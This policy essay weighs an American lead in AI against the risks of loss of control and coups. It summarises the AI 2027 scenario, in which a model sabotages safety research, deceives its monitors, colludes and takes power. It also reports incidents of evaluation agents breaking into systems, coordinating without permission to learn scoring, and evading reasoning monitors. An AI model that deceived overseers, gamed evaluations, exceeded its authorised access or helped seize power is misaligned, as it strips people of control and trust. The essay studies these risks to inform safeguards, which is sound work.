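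Governments often try to prove their intentions with costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Spending money alone does not work here. Suppose dominance is worth 50 points to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a Chinese attack to prevent it would do 20 points of damage to either. The restrained government would pay up to 20 points to reassure China. The aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the attack and gain dominance too, so it could match any payment the restrained government was willing to make.

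A penalty for breaking the promise is more convincing, provided it exceeds the 50 points the aggressive government would gain. Public promises put a country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant country would care less about its reputation abroad. Congress could increase the political penalty by insisting that presidents consult it before a first strike. The wording would need care, because one earlier bill covered only operations that last, or that the president expects to last, more than a week, and an attack by AI might be over sooner.

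The United States could also try to make abuse impossible by building AI that lacks the abilities needed for dominance, or that refuses to use them. Removing the abilities is difficult because they may come with general intelligence. An AI that only did scientific research might still produce discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. China would also need to know that the United States was not secretly running other systems, which could require intrusive checks on American data centres.

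Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would be cheap and could start soon. However, models do not always follow their specifications, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing requests that violate the rule. The rule could also conflict with the entente. Amodei hopes that democracies will offer information services that autocracies cannot block, and a model that followed the rule might refuse to help provide them.

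Some proposals are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the condition that it would lose them if it attacked anyone. It might try to retake them, but it would have to do so at the same moment as the attack. The host might also steal the models running on the chips, which makes the idea hard to combine with strict security. Another proposal is to build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, but both sides would have reason to deceive the sensors. A missile that cannot enter a particular country's airspace would be easier to trust, because the restriction depends only on detecting the missile's own location.

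A third device would automatically disable important American systems, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The sanctions did return in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to enforce it. A device that worked without any government's involvement could cripple American defences after a false alarm.

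Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably fail if China were certain that the United States could achieve dominance and wanted to use it. If China were less certain, partial reassurance until it caught up might be enough to dissuade it from attacking. The measures are therefore most likely to work before the American lead becomes overwhelming, when American officials will also see the least need for them.

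### Countries outside the coalition

Nearly four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They would share the dangers of a race without a say in it, and whether they benefited from an American lead would depend largely on the US government. Many of their governments might value a balanced world as highly as an American-led one. If so, the earlier calculation gives them no reason to accept any added risk.

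Sullivan and Feldman expect many countries to be uneasy in World 2, because they would doubt that the United States would look beyond its own interests. They compare winning trust to the task Washington faced in 1945, but think it would be far harder now. Even in the 1940s, American secrecy about the atomic bomb drove Britain, a close ally, to build its own.

American talk about China can cause unease too. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, argues that calling China "militarily existential" makes negotiations with Beijing unrealistic and is unlikely to rally anxious Western democracies. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though the study did not test political leaders, who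 make the decisions.

The entente would also need a membership rule. A strict test of democracy would exclude the Gulf monarchies, where American companies are building large data centres. Amodei considers such countries a moderate risk, because their governments could seize the data centres and run the models for their own purposes. A looser test would admit these monarchies but weaken the claim that the entente exists to defend democracy.

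The coalition's choice of what to share would matter as much as its choice of whom to share it with. If it offered access to AI over the internet, it could withdraw that access in any dispute, so a country that built its hospitals and ministries around the service would become dependent on Washington. Giving a country the model weights would be a more credible promise of lasting access, but nobody could take them back or stop them from spreading. Sharing products such as vaccines, seeds and reactor designs would bring many of the benefits without handing over the AI, but it would not let poorer countries develop an AI industry, and they would still depend on others for new discoveries.

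Other countries can bargain for better terms as long as they have another supplier. If Chinese open-weight models remain only months behind, a government that dislikes the American offer can use them instead, so the United States has to compete on price and reliability. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman propose that American development agencies help pay for AI infrastructure abroad. In the New '90s, the alternative would be more than a year out of date, and countries would find it much harder to refuse American terms.

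Countries outside the coalition could also press for rules that bind both rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states agree on mandatory safety tests and on monitoring for dangerous capabilities, and work together on safety techniques and preventing severe misuse. Inspections would show whether each side was complying, and economic sanctions could punish violations. Rival governments can share these goals regardless of which one leads.

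One possible forum is the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as India and other large democracies, so an agreement there could reach countries that the entente would exclude or oppose. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so a vague text is likely. A real duty to disclose serious AI accidents would help countries without advanced AI, because they would learn about dangers they cannot investigate themselves. A government trying to protect a lead would be especially reluctant to accept such a duty.

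## Loss of control and seizure of power inside the leading state

Americans would benefit little from their country's lead in AI if the government lost control of the technology or a small group used it to seize power. The New '90s scenario excludes both dangers by assuming that alignment succeeds and that the state keeps its legitimacy. Yet successful alignment could threaten the state by making a coup easier, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants would also help an owner who wanted to take power.

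### Two endings that begin with an American lead

The best-known story about such a lead is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of DeepCent, China's best developer, in mid-2026. Evaluators measured a similar real-world gap that year.

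OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. China pulls its developers into a single project, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By March, OpenBrain's Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent is only two months behind, but at that pace OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months.

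Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and could check its honesty only where the right answer was known. It came to value research, growth and influence, and treats the company's written rules as an annoyance. It plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

The safety team notices, but its evidence is circumstantial. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that research. Tools for detecting deceptive thoughts inside the model keep raising alarms, but they also raise false ones. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Agent-4 was plotting, and that an alarm goes off 90 per cent of the time if it is and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. One alarm would raise the chance to 25 per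 cent, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 50 per cent. That is frightening, but an executive who wants to carry on could still argue that the evidence is inconclusive.

After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In October 2027 the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two.

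| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| Agent-4 | Builds Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 | Researchers catch it lying and shut it down |
| American lead | Grows to three months | Disappears by December 2027, returns in 2028 |
| Treaty with China | 2029, a sham arranged by the two countries' AI systems | 2028, negotiated mostly by AI |
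| World in 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | World government under obvious American control |
| Who holds power | AI | The committee, unless it gives power back |

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they found it the most plausible. In it, Agent-5 gains trust by being extremely useful to officials, and nothing visibly goes wrong for more than two years. A bigger lead doesn't make the Americans more careful. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" after China, by then three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause.

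In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, whose answers contradict one another. OpenBrain then replaces it with a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its thoughts. This narrows the company's lead. To protect the rest, the president uses the Defense Production Act, with the other American companies' agreement, to close five competing projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The lead still disappears by December 2027, but the extra computing power slowly restores it.

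The ending in which humanity survives is therefore the closer match to the New '90s, with a single national project under government control and a dominant United States. But only ten to twenty people control the AI, about half of them technology executives and the rest officials, including the president. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028. *AI 2027* leaves open whether they later hand control to elected institutions or use the AI to end democracy, but predicts that they cannot put off the choice forever.

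The slowdown ending is a problem for RAND's assumption about legitimacy. In it, a superhuman model is released to the public in May 2028 with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. People start to feel optimistic only after the treaty with China in July, and the vice president wins the election easily in November. A government with such a tool could be popular without being accountable, and opinion polls would not show whether it was accountable.

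### Later dates and RAND's version

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their forecasts later. Notes they added to the scenario explain that 2027 was the year they thought most likely when they published it, but their median estimates, with even odds of an earlier or later date, were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, saw a subsequent postponement as confirmation that people had taken a work of fiction too seriously, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled.

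Some evidence from 2026 also suggests a slower schedule. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50 per cent faster by early 2026, whereas Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up that October. Anthropic may be further along. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

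A delay of a few years would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it would not change how a committee behaves when the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is close behind. The committee's behaviour is the more useful part of the scenario.

RAND's scenario *The AGI Coup* also ends with AI systems in power, after they escape the companies that were racing to build them. Pavel and colleagues classify this as centralised development, but competition causes much of the harm, as in *AI 2027*. Neither story describes a country with a secure lead of more than a year. Both are therefore stronger evidence against racing than against centralisation, although OpenBrain refused to stop when it was winning, which suggests that a comfortable lead doesn't guarantee caution.

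### What developers know about their models

The race ending depends on a misaligned model passing its developer's tests. Developers in 2026 could not confidently rule this out for their own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour. If it has, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on there being no such misalignment than on containing it. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological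 misuse that it had missed for eleven months.

In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

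Limited capability offers little reassurance about the New '90s, because AGI would be far more capable. Safety would have to come from the alignment training and safeguards that METR found less convincing.

OpenAI's tests did catch a problem before release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

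The decision shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure can still hold back a product. How reassuring this is depends on what the tests measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on existing tests. A developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes could end up with an honest model or one that is better at hiding its dishonesty.

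Misbehaviour has also gone beyond tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found the next month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents had coordinated on a large scale without permission, though this was far from an attempt to take over the world. In the slowdown ending, the committee tries to stop this kind of coordination by cutting the links between copies of Agent-4.

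The plan that works in that ending also looks less secure than it did in 2025, because it relies on people being able to read a model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute also says that "alignment is not solved".

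### Would one project be easier to keep safe?

The best safety argument for a dominant project is that its lead would give it time to slow down. If a leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. A two-month lead, like OpenBrain's, lets the leader stop for two months or work at half speed for four, while a 14-month lead extends those periods to 14 and 28 months. These figures assume that the rival maintains its pace and steals nothing.

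Competing companies find it hard to use even the time they have. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the criticism that Anthropic's newer safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A government project would escape this commercial pressure and leave fewer separate developers who could make a fatal mistake.

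But a mistake in the only project would affect everything built on it. If the armed forces, the tax office and the electricity grid all used copies of one model, they would all share its flaws. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines a small example, the four break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed before the White House accord. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet.

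Models from different developers could check one another's work, so the others might catch a flaw in one unless they shared it. But the models might also collude. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI betrays its government to make a deal with its American counterpart.

Secrecy is probably the more serious problem, because outsiders sometimes help to expose what has gone wrong at a developer. Anthropic found three of the four incidents when it first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity. It found the fourth while gathering records that METR had asked for, then searched 481 million records, chosen more broadly, and found no other case as serious. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

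A guarded national project would have fewer such outsiders. In *AI 2027*, the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses people who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. Yet the committee votes only after a leak, and outside researchers expose Agent-4. Measures that protect a lead from Chinese spies can therefore also make a misaligned model harder to discover.

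The government could reduce this problem by giving a large group of independent critics security clearances, full access to the models and the right to report to Congress. That would be much better than no outside scrutiny, but the project's leaders would have some influence over who got clearance, and the critics could not publish their evidence for other scientists to test. Cotra's argument for openness is strongest while the science is this young, because nobody yet knows which evidence matters.

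### When the AI obeys the wrong people

Even if alignment were solved, the question of whom the AI obeys would remain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so. The systems they describe would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

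Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed other people to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decisions. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each participant has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or talking, the chance that nobody does either is about 77 per cent for a plot that needs five people and less than 1 per cent for one that needs a hundred.

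AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup more likely.

An institution's leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and might do so openly. *AI 2027* gives the example of a president who claims the right, as commander-in-chief, to command all military AI. If the systems obey any order that is not flagrantly illegal, whether they obey a particular order depends largely on how the president words it.

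AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve their users while serving whoever had secretly influenced their training. Because AI helps to build later AI, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and spread through the government and the economy before anyone found it.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They would get better strategic and political advice than their opponents, along with stronger means of persuasion and cyberattack. They could use these to gain power gradually, until they were strong enough to take the rest of it. The danger is greater when one project is far ahead of the others, and when only a few people inside that project can use its best model. In the New '90s, the government deliberately limits who may use AGI, so the policy itself creates at least some of this concentration.

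A coup of this kind would also make loss of control more likely. Someone who seized power with AI's help would have to trust it with enormous authority and could not easily ask human experts to check it, because those experts might expose the plot. If the AI were secretly misaligned, it might soon take control from the new dictator.

### Safeguards

The check that soldiers and officials provide could survive even if AI replaces them. Developers could train military systems to refuse to take part in a coup, and to stay neutral when the constitution is unclear. Such a system might be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier, but its reliability would depend on who wrote its instructions and who could change them. In the slowdown ending, the whole committee has to approve any change, and its members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AI. These rules protect committee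 members from each other much more than they protect everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

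Congress, the courts and the opposition party could have access to advanced AI without the general public having it, so sharing it with them would be compatible with restricting dangerous technology. A legislature with AI as good as the president's would be much better able to spot an abuse of power. In the slowdown ending, both parties' candidates get the same help from AI in the election, but only because enough of the committee agrees.

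Audits for hidden loyalties and tests for misalignment both look for an aim that the model conceals, so better tools would help with both. But the controls in the White House accord check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so they would not catch a loyalty that the developer's own leaders intended. Under the accord, audit results go to a committee of the company's board, which might stop a chief executive who acted alone but would find it much harder to stop a conspiracy between the company's leaders and the president.

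Buying from several suppliers works only if the suppliers are independent. The Pentagon could still run its drones on one company's model and its communications on another's under RAND's close public-private partnership, but not after a merger like the one in *AI 2027*.

All of these safeguards have to be in place early. *AI 2027* suggests that the decisive struggle within the committee would most likely happen in 2028, and that outsiders might still not know the result in 2030. If an official tried to introduce an audit after that struggle, the AI advising everyone else might oppose it.

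### The dangers of having several projects

Some would reply that several competing projects would be no safer, since each would have a leader who might be tempted by power and a model that might escape control. Whether more projects help depends on how many of them have to fail before disaster follows. Suppose each project independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a particular way:

| | One project | Four equal projects |
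|---|---|---|
| Disaster needs only one failure | 10% | 34% |
| Disaster needs at least three failures | 10% | 0.4% |

Competition between AI companies offers better protection against coups than against accidents. A model that escaped and released a biological weapon would belong in the upper row, because three safe models elsewhere might not be able to undo the harm. A coup is more likely to belong in the lower row, because the other companies' AI could help courts, journalists and loyal soldiers resist it.

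The protection against a coup is weaker than it appears in the table, because the projects would not be independent. A president could pressure all four companies at once, and one company whose research suddenly accelerated could leave the others too far behind to resist it. Having several projects still makes it easier for outsiders to notice when one developer is unusually careless. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, an assessment that would have been impossible with a single secret developer.

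If capable AI spread well beyond a few companies, other dangers would grow. Pavel and colleagues warn that the world could become unstable if non-state groups gained much more power. Having several states with advanced AI would limit what an American dictator could do abroad, but it would do little to protect Americans living under one. A foreign rival could also give a would-be dictator an excuse to claim emergency powers.

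Kokotajlo and his co-authors now favour keeping several projects and slowing all of them down. Rodriguez and Cox describe the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that the ban is working. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of alignment research and efforts to spread control of the technology widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep developing AI during that time, but slowly.

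Support for a slower pace has grown inside the industry. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July to support international work on the tools needed to pace development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Choussat and Khoja think the two countries could enforce a slowdown without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major companies.

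Such an agreement would reduce the pressure to ignore a warning like the one about Agent-4, and it would leave in place competitors who could resist a coup. The auditors would also be outsiders with a right to see the evidence. But the United States would have to open its most valuable laboratories to inspection and accept that China would stay close behind, and the New '90s is meant to avoid both.
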